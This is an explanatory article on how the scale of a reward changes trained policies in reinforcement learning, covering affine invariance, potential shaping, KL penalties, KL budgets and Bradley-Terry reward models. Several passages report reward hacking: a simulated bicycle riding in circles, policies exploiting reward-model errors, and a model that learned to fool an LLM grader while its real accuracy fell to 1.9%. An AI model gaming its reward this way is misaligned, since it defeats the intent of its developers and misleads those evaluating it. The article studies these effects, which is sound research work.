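# When the scale of a reward changes the trained policy: KL penalties, entropy bonuses, summed rewards and risk

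## Why multiplying a reward usually changes nothing

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. For a language model, the action is usually a whole response to a prompt, and the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to score responses.

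Rewards have no natural unit. One designer gives 1 point for a won game, another gives 100, and textbook theory treats the two as the same task. This equivalence is a theorem with a very short proof, but it assumes a particular objective. Many systems now train on a different objective, such as one that adds a KL penalty (a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model), and the theorem may then no longer apply.

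The definitions are standard, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set them out in full. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. An agent that follows π receives a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return G is their discounted sum:

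G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.60 to the return. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite, so 1 point per step forever comes to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so one policy can produce different returns on different runs. The theory therefore ranks policies by their expected (average) return, J(π) = E[G]. An optimal policy is any policy with the highest J.

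Now replace every reward r by a·r + b, where the scale a is greater than 0 and the shift b is any number. This is a positive affine transformation. If the stream of rewards never ends, then:

G′ = Σ γᵗ(a·rₜ + b) = a·G + b/(1 − γ)

J′(π) = E[G′] = a·J(π) + b/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by a positive number never changes which of two numbers is larger, so a·r + b ranks all policies in the same order as r, and the best policy stays the best. Preserving the whole ranking matters because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, practical algorithms do not always find the global optimum. The multiplier a must be positive because a = 0 makes all policies equal and a negative a reverses the ranking. If every episode instead lasts exactly H steps, the last term becomes b·(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)), which is also the same for every policy. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation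 under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses the identity in this fixed-length form.

The second line follows from the linearity of expectation: the average of a·G + c is a times the average of G, plus c. Nonlinear transformations can change which policy has the higher expected return, even when they keep every outcome in order. Suppose one policy earns 5 for certain and another earns 0 or 9 on a coin flip. The expected returns are 5 and 4.5. Multiplying the rewards by 10 and adding 3 gives 53 and 48, so the first policy is still ahead. Squaring the rewards instead gives 25 and 40.5, which puts the second policy ahead. Similarly, in utility theory, the branch of economics that models choice under uncertainty, preferences between gambles determine a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Some measures that compare reward functions therefore treat r and a·r as equivalent.

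### Potential shaping

Some other changes to a reward are also harmless, but the hints designers often add to a sparse reward, such as a little credit for getting closer to the goal, can backfire. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard example, a simulated bicycle from 1998. The designers rewarded progress toward a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting those rewards without reaching the goal.

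Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which hints are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is potential shaping. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs, because the γΦ(s′) from one step meets the −Φ(s) of the next. If Φ is bounded and the run never ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The policy has no influence over where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Riding in a circle stops paying, since the agent gives back on the way round whatever it earned on the way out.

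Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, positive linear rescaling and adding potential differences are the only changes to a reward that are guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal.

A constant shift is a special case of potential shaping. If every state has the potential Φ = −b/(1 − γ), the shaping formula adds exactly b per step. In tasks that can end, however, potential shaping requires Φ to be 0 in terminal states, the states where an episode stops. Otherwise, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over after n steps, and it depends on where the agent finished. The method in that paper deliberately keeps this term to encourage lasting exploration and relies on a later stage to recover the optimal policy. A constant shift violates the requirement unless b is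 0, because its potential is the same in every state, including terminal ones.

### When episodes can end early

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the trained policy, even without a penalty term or other complication, if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. A positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative one penalizes it for doing so.

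An agent in a room has two actions. "Exit" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it was. With γ = 0.95, the best policy is to exit at once, because each step of waiting multiplies the value of the exit reward by 0.95. The table shows the return of four plans under this reward and three altered versions of it.

| Plan | r | 10·r | r + 0.1 until exit | r + 0.1, and 0.1 per step forever after exit |
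|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at once | 1.000 | 10.000 | 1.100 | 3.000 |
| Wait 1 step, then exit | 0.950 | 9.500 | 1.145 | 2.950 |
| Wait 10 steps, then exit | 0.599 | 5.987 | 1.461 | 2.599 |
| Never exit | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

Multiplying the reward by 10 does not change the order of the plans. Adding 0.1 per step reverses it, because each further step of waiting now increases the return, and the best plan is never to leave. With a limit of 20 steps per episode, the agent would wait 19 times and leave on the last step, for a return of 1.660. In the last column, the added 0.1 continues after the exit, so every plan gains exactly 2, which is 0.1/(1 − 0.95), and the order is the same as with the original reward.

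With a shift of b, staying forever is worth b/(1 − γ) and leaving at once is worth 1 + b, so the agent stays whenever b exceeds (1 − γ)/γ. That threshold is about 0.111 at γ = 0.9, 0.053 at γ = 0.95 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. A shift of 0.1 therefore makes the agent stay at γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, but not at γ = 0.9.

A negative shift can instead make the agent end the episode early. Suppose a goal worth 1 is three steps away, an exit worth 0 is one step away, and there is no discounting. If 0.6 is subtracted from the reward at each step, reaching the goal returns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and exiting returns −0.6, so the agent exits.

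Both effects have appeared in imitation learning, where a discriminator network scores how closely an agent's actions resemble an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls them survival bias and termination bias. A reward formula that gives only positive numbers encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and one that gives only negative numbers encourages it to end the episode as soon as it can. As in the table, this happens because the terminal state implicitly gives a reward of 0, which is lower than any positive reward and higher than any negative one.

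The problem is harder to notice when the reward is learned from data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) studies rewards learned from comparisons between two behaviour clips of equal length. Adding a constant to such a reward changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so the comparisons can't be used to determine the constant. The fitted network's reward can therefore include an arbitrary constant, which may determine whether the agent gets a higher total reward by ending an episode.

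The experiments used 90 small gridworlds and 1,080 learning runs. They compared two uses of one learned function, maximizing its sum over time and taking the action with the highest immediate score. Shifting the function's values can change the first but not the second. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better use could be predicted from whether the truly best policy ends the episode and the largest total reward on any loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting state. Without discounting, an agent maximizing the sum should never end the episode if some loop has a positive total, because it can collect that reward forever, and should always end it if every loop has a negative total.

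To fix this, Knox and colleagues treat a finished episode as continuing in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where the reward is fixed at 0, and they include time in that state in the comparison data. The fixed 0 provides a reference point for measuring the shift. This did not entirely remove the bias in their tests. It also assumes that the people making the comparisons value the time after the end at 0, as the same group had explained in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They may not if, for example, finishing early frees a robot for other useful work. Other researchers force all episodes to the same length.

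The exception mostly doesn't apply to language-model training. The model usually receives a reward of 0 for every token (a word or piece of a word) except the last, where it receives one score for the whole response. A constant added to that score is therefore added once per response, regardless of length. Adding a positive constant at every token would reward longer responses.

### A moved optimum and a moved optimizer

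So far we have considered whether changing the reward changes which policy has the highest expected return. But an algorithm still has to find that policy, and changing the reward can substantially affect the search even when the optimal policy stays the same.

Plain gradient ascent is the simplest example. Each update adds η·∇J to the policy's parameters θ, where η is the learning rate and ∇J, the gradient, is the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Multiplying the reward by a constant *a* changes the gradient to *a*·∇J. A learning rate of 0.001 with rewards ten times as large therefore produces exactly the updates that 0.01 would have produced with the original rewards. The run may overshoot if *a* is large or progress slowly if *a* is small, but the same θ still maximizes expected return. For one such method, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration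 and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, say that dividing the learning rate by the factor that multiplied the reward compensates for the change.

Most deep learning uses adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which do much of this division automatically. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and moves each parameter by η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the reward by a multiplies both m and √v by a, so the factor cancels except for its effect relative to ε. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that if ε = 0 and the factor stays constant throughout training, Adam's path does not change. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the difference is negligible until the gradients shrink to about that size, when the steps fall to roughly half. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement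 Learning* (2026) recommends dividing the step by the size of the gradient for plain gradient descent, but finds no need to do so for Adam or its relative RMSProp.

In practice the cancellation is less complete than the formula suggests. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says adaptive optimizers have only "some degree of invariance" to reward scale, and reports that retuning the learning rate for each scale was enough in a tiny problem but not in larger ones. One probable reason is that many agents also train a value network to predict returns. If the rewards grow a thousandfold, the network's outputs must grow by the same factor, while Adam's steps stay the same size.

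Adding a constant to every reward also disrupts learning, even in tasks that never end, where the proof applies in full. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a cycle, where one transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. They share an offset of 100 and differ from it by at most about 1. Until a network learns the offset accurately, errors in it swamp the differences between states. Adding c to every reward raises the offset by c/(1 − γ). In the paper's experiments, standard methods then learned much worse, while methods that subtract the average reward were unaffected. If episodes end, the offset also depends on how much time is left, which the network must estimate too, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes.

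Shifting every reward by a constant can also help learning. Sun and colleagues show that, for methods that learn action values, a shift is equivalent to changing the initial estimates. If you subtract a constant from every reward and start all estimates near 0, the estimate for each action the agent tries falls below the estimates for untried actions, so even a greedy agent explores. In their maze, where only the far corner gave a reward, a negative shift sped up learning markedly and beat a standard exploration bonus. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) had already proved the corresponding result for potential shaping when the agent stores its estimates in a table.

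If changing the reward scale affects only the optimizer, a new learning rate, better starting values or more training can bring the agent back to the same policy, but if it changes the optimum, more training takes the agent closer to a different policy. These cases are harder to tell apart in a real run, which stops well before any optimum and may end with a merely decent policy, so two trained policies can differ even when their objectives have the same optimum. Still, when a change of reward scale changes a result, the first thing to determine is whether the optimum changed.

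### A test for scale

Multiplying the reward by a leaves the optimum unchanged if every term in the full training objective that affects the ranking of policies scales by the same factor. A term that is identical for all policies, such as b/(1 − γ) in the proof, does not affect the ranking and can be ignored.

Suppose policy A has an expected return of 10 and policy B has 8, and the objective also subtracts a cost that is not part of the reward, 3 for A and 0 for B. B scores higher, 8 to 7. If we double the reward but not the cost, A scores higher, 17 to 16. If we double both, B still scores higher, 16 to 14.

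## The KL penalty: scale decides how far the model moves from its starting point

A reward model is reliable only for text similar to the text it learned from, and a language model that trains on its score alone tends to drift toward odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty. The starting model from which it measures distance, called the reference policy, is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt with possible responses y, the objective is:

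J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The KL term is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference rarely gives. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

Multiplying the reward by a factor *a* changes the first term but not the second, so this objective fails the test for scale. The optimal policy has a simple formula, which shows exactly how it depends on *a*.

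### The optimal policy

Define a candidate policy π* by taking each response's reference probability, multiplying it by exp(r/β), and dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

This operation is exponential tilting. To see that π* is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Putting that into the objective makes π_ref cancel:

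J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is 0 only when π = π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this short proof of a long-known result. The proof assumes the reward has an upper limit, which keeps Z finite.

The reward appears in the formula only as r/β, so multiplying r by a has the same effect as replacing β with β/a, the effective KL coefficient. This also holds for a network too small to represent π*, because a·E[r] − β·KL equals a times E[r] − (β/a)·KL, and the factor a doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective.

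Adding a constant b to every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, because it multiplies each term and Z by the same factor, exp(b/β). Each prompt has its own Z, so b can differ between prompts. For example, adding 3 points to the reward of every answer to one question, but not to the answers to another, doesn't change the optimum.

If the reward's scale differs by prompt, with a factor a(x) on prompt x, the policy trains on that prompt with an effective KL coefficient of β/a(x). It therefore moves far from the reference on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Some training methods introduce such factors, for example through group normalization.

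Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a worse one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1. The reference policy gives the worse one 90% of the time and the better one 10%. With β = 1, the better response gets probability 0.1·e/(0.9 + 0.1·e) = 0.232. The table shows what happens when we multiply both rewards by the same factor and keep β at 1.

| Reward multiplied by | Effective KL coefficient | Probability of the better response | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
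|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.155 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.408 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.943 | 1.958 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.298 |

Without the penalty, the optimal policy in every row would always give the better response. The penalty also means that changing the reward's scale can reverse the ranking of two fixed policies. A policy that always gives the better response has a KL divergence of log 10 = 2.303 nats from the reference, so at the original scale it scores 1 − 2.303 = −1.303, below the reference policy's 0.1. With the reward multiplied by 5, it scores 5 − 2.303 = 2.697, above the reference policy's 0.5.

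The optimum still depends on the reward's scale when the arguments of the KL penalty are reversed. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also derive the optimum for a penalty of β·KL(π_ref‖π), which is β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the better response then has probability 0.316, 0.585 and 0.824 at scales of 1, 2 and 5. These numbers differ from those in the table, but they again depend on β and a only through the ratio β/a.

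### One path, many scales

As the effective coefficient falls from very large to very small, the optimal policy moves along a curve, called the regularization path, from the reference policy to the highest-reward responses. Changing the scale of a reward only moves the policy along this curve, so any policy it produces could also be produced by changing β.

Expected reward never falls as the scale grows. If we write λ for a/β, expected reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the original reward under the current policy. It therefore rises quickly while good and bad responses are both common, and stops rising when all remaining responses score the same. In the example, raising the scale from 1 to 2 adds 0.219 to the probability of the better response, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.057.

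Given the reference policy and one point on the path, we can compute the rest. The ratio π*/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to the power k, multiplying by π_ref and normalizing gives the optimum for β/k. For example, squaring the ratios at scale 1 turns 0.232 into 0.451 with no further training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this relation, which it takes from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, to estimate how a model would behave under a slightly different β and to pick a coefficient for each training example. The estimate is approximate for a language model that writes one token at a time.

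Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, which also moves the model along the path. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first ends at π_ref·exp(r/β), up to normalization. Each later round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so the second ends at π_ref·exp(2r/β) and the kth at π_ref·exp(k·r/β). This is the same optimum as one round with β/k, or one round with the reward multiplied by k. In the example, five rounds at β = 1 would bring the probability of the better response to 0.943.

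Real runs don't always match this equivalence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) state the β/k result and then test it on summarizing Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the judge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% with a tuned, fixed β, and no value of β closed the gap. They attribute the difference to the path training takes, because the gradients shrink late in each round and the policy settles where small changes to its parameters reduce the reward only slightly and the reward model is more accurate. However, one of their four models did about equally well either way (82.0% with resets and 82.5% without).

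### Which responses win

For any two responses, Z cancels from the ratio of their optimal probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues base their analysis on the resulting identity:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a factor above 10⁴³. The paper describes this β as commonly used. Few reward models are accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify that much confidence. Dividing all the rewards by 100 would reduce the factor to e, about 2.7.

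When one response is more likely under the reference policy but another has a higher reward, the reward's scale determines which is more likely after training. The paper includes a small simulation with two clusters of good responses, or modes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the identity, the two are equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The simulated policy indeed put more probability on the first mode at β = 0.15 and on the second at β = 0.10. A developer who kept β at 0.15 could cause the same switch by multiplying the rewards by more than about 1.14.

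Scale does not change the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards, which stay what they were under the reference policy for any a and β. Equal rewards are normal in mathematics and programming tasks, where a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every other answer. If the reference policy gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

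GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety often seen after reinforcement learning can be a property of the objective, and they propose to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes all sampled responses whose reward reaches some threshold and picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference policy finds most likely. Each response y above the threshold then gets the reward:

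r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Rarer responses get a larger bonus, so tilting gives every good response the same weight. If both responses in the 0.9/0.1 example were correct, the rare one's bonus would be larger by log 9 ≈ 2.197 at β = 1, and each response would end up with probability 0.5.

The bonus is in units of β, so it has the intended effect at only one reward scale, and any rescaling has to come before the augmentation. Suppose a later step in the training code doubles the augmented rewards and leaves β at 1. The rare response's bonus then multiplies its odds by 81 instead of 9, and the optimum becomes 0.1 for the common response and 0.9 for the rare one, reversing the reference policy's probabilities.

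In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for printing either 1 or 2 in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up printing only one number, mostly the 1 that the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs printed both numbers about equally often and were just as accurate. The identity explains why training didn't even out the two answers, since the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them. For the same reason, it doesn't explain a complete collapse unless the base model almost never printed the other number. Dymetman offers a possible reason for the collapse. With 0/1 rewards and an unrestricted policy, lowering β moves the optimum toward the base model restricted to its correct answers, which keeps all their variety. A real network can only approximate that distribution, and at small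 β an approximation that puts nearly all its probability on a few safe answers scores better than one that keeps the variety but includes some errors.

On open-ended chat prompts, MARA's training reward was about the same as a standard method's (15.42 against 15.56), and its score from a second reward model, not used in training, was higher (1.45 against 1.28). The version with the reversed penalty scored 1.60 on the second model. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the smaller gain is somewhat uncertain. Two measures of variety improved, but a third, based on meaning, did not. In a drug-design test, MARA produced somewhat more high-scoring molecules in each of four comparisons (for example, 6,834 against 6,569), though the differences were often within the variation between runs. Broader chemical variety hardly changed.

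### How far is too far

Moving along the path raises the reward that the policy trains on. Whether it also improves the responses depends on how good that reward is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the difference by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

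gold score = d·(c₁ − c₂·log d)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks at log d = c₁/c₂ − 1, and then falls, even as the proxy score keeps climbing. For a policy trained with a fixed β, then, a reward scale can be too large as well as too small.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same regardless of the coefficient, and the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. Most of their runs used no penalty, so they could rescale their reward models after training and expect no difference. With β = 0, the scale does not affect the optimum, and Adam cancels most of its effect on the updates.

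Later results agree only in part. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient for two algorithms and found nearly the same trade-off between reward and distance for both, but it scored the policies with a reward model, not an independent judge. The reset experiments of Ackermann and colleagues are a counterexample, since their policies reached better gold scores than policies trained with a fixed penalty of any strength. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but the penalty became unnecessary once the reward model was retrained to score unfamiliar responses cautiously.

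The quality of the reward seems to explain much of the disagreement. On grade-school mathematics with a rule that checks the answer, Ackermann and colleagues' smallest model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. When a language model graded the answers instead, a larger model trained without a penalty learned to fool the grader, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, it rose to 55.5%. Several recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In those runs, the reward's scale no longer affects the optimum, at least through the penalty.

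*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why the gain in reward initially rises with the square root of KL, and also accounts for the amount of training data. In its model, the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy may move at most K nats from a reference that is independent of the rewards. A standard inequality limits the policy's gain to K/t + t·σ²/2 for every positive t, and the tightest of these limits is σ·√(2K). A similar argument shows that M human comparisons can't support a gain much above σ·√(2·log M), apart from a factor for how many of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. Moving more than roughly log M nats from the reference therefore adds no gain and risks exploiting errors. The paper's experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and that whole increase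 would justify only about 6 more nats. The predicted dependence on M fitted the data well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, including when exponentially tilted policies were computed directly from 8,192 sampled responses per prompt.

All this assumes that extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. We can add a third response to the 0.9/0.1 example, gibberish that the reference policy produces one time in a million and that the reward model mistakenly scores at 20. At β = 1, the gibberish has a weight of 10⁻⁶·e²⁰, about 485, and the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. If we halve all the rewards, its share drops to 2.0%.

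If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum, however small the reward's scale. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. Such a policy produces responses with a reward above some huge threshold t with a probability of about c/t. This adds roughly c to the average reward, and the KL penalty shrinks toward 0 as t grows. Because the policy hardly ever departs from the reference, its true quality is no better than before. If the reward's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

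Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for adversarial inputs, but producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Such a search can miss what a long training run finds, however. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a reward model with arbitrary strings of tokens. Under a KL penalty, the targeted score kept rising and its upper tail grew heavier, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then declined.

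The same researchers made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but with β = 1 the policy's quality, measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes making a rare response many times more likely, gave steadier results. The result still depends on the reward's scale, because scaling up the reward doesn't change the penalty.

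### A fixed budget absorbs the scale

Published values of β can't be compared without knowing how widely each reward varies, and the units of a learned reward depend on how developers trained the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports the best human ratings at coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at 0 and 2. Zhang and colleagues used 1, which could be a stronger or weaker penalty than InstructGPT's, depending on the spread of the two rewards.

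Instead of penalizing the KL divergence, a developer can set a limit K and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes neither which policies are within the limit nor how they rank by expected reward, so the optimal policy stays the same.

A KL budget K still involves a penalty, because one can solve the problem by maximizing E[r] − m·KL(π‖π_ref), with the multiplier m chosen so that the solution's KL is exactly K. Multiplying the reward by a also multiplies the required m by a, so their ratio, which determines the policy, doesn't change. With a budget of 0.408 nats, the better response in the 0.9/0.1 example gets probability 0.451 at every scale, and the multiplier is 0.5 for the original reward, 1 for the doubled reward and 2.5 for the reward multiplied by 5.

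Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of this early on, when they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. So the researchers adjusted β during training to reach a target distance, 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for descriptiveness. After each step, they computed the relative error and updated the coefficient:

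e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

The controller raises β when the policy is too far from the starting model and lowers it when the policy is too close. A larger reward pushes the policy further away, so the controller raises β until the distance is back on target. Because β can change by at most 2% per update, raising it tenfold to match a tenfold increase in the reward takes at least 117 updates, during which the policy trains with too weak a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues also normalized their reward model to a variance of 1 on the starting model's text. In their summarization runs, which used fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03, this normalization was the only protection against a change in the reward's scale.

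A controller that adjusts the KL coefficient can also overcorrect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with an adaptive coefficient in which the policy moved far from the original, the penalty grew until it dominated the objective, and the reward began to drop halfway through training.

For tasks with 0/1 rewards, Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate μ and calculating β from it. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the tilting formula gives β = 1/log[μ(1 − p)/((1 − μ)p)]. Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 requires β = 0.228. If a correct answer earned 5 points instead of 1, β = 1.138 would give the same policy.

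A KL cap keeps the trained policy from changing when the reward is rescaled, but it doesn't protect against a wrong reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a policy restricted to a smaller region is still trained to maximize a flawed reward. Kwa and colleagues expect that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy under a KL cap would use its permitted divergence on rare mistakes that score extremely high.

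A single budget also doesn't protect against a reward scale that varies between prompts, because developers usually limit the average distance over all prompts, so one multiplier applies to them all. Suppose two prompts both match the 0.9/0.1 example and the average budget is 0.408 nats. If their rewards have the same scale, the better response gets a probability of 0.451 on each. If the second prompt's rewards are 5 times as large, the optimal policy uses nearly the whole budget on that prompt, and the better response gets a probability of 0.160 on the first prompt and 0.618 on the second. Multiplying both prompts' rewards by 10 would not change those two probabilities.

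## What sets the scale of a learned reward

When a reward model learns from human choices, no designer picks the size of its numbers. The fitting procedure sets it, and a policy trained with a fixed β then moves further or less far as a result. Labellers usually see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Most developers fit these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that

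P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If a share p of labellers prefers one response to another, the loss for that pair is lowest when the rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference.

| Share preferring the better response | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 62% | 0.5 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
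| 95% | 3 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 100% | infinite |

Chess ratings use the same formula in different units, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates that labellers pick the better response about 67.5% of the time if the reward gaps between random pairs of responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

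The gap between two responses' learned rewards measures how consistently labellers prefer one to the other, not how important the choice is. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer an answer that spells a patient's name correctly to one that misspells it, but only 70% prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a dangerous dose, because the rest don't notice the danger. The fitted gaps are 4.60 and 0.85, so spelling the name correctly raises the reward more than five times as much as giving the safe dose.

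### What comparisons leave open

The model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the data can't determine a constant added to all of them. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as 103 and 102. Since such a constant doesn't affect the optimum under a KL penalty either, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The constant does matter if someone compares scores across prompts, for example to discard every response that scores below 2. Labellers could supply the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts, which the theory allows, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* points out. Such pairs also tend to have larger gaps in reward, which makes them easier to label correctly.

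Whether comparisons determine the reward's scale depends on the labellers' mistakes. Skalse and colleagues worked out what one could learn about the reward in a sequential task from unlimited data of each kind. They assumed that noisy labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise level.

| Data | Scale | What else stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of behaviour | Fixed | Rewards for impossible steps |
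| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Fixed | Potential shaping that shifts all returns equally; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of any pieces of behaviour | Open | Rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps 0 at 0 |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | Open | At least the same shaping and unreachable steps |
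| Noiseless choices between lotteries over episodes | Open | The same shaping and unreachable steps, and nothing more |

Noisy labels tell us more about the size of a reward gap than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how close two options are. A labeller who never errs picks the better option every time, whether it is ahead by 0.1 or by 10. Lotteries help somewhat, since someone who is indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C must value B exactly halfway between A and C. But this gives only the ratio of the two gaps, which stays the same if every reward is doubled.

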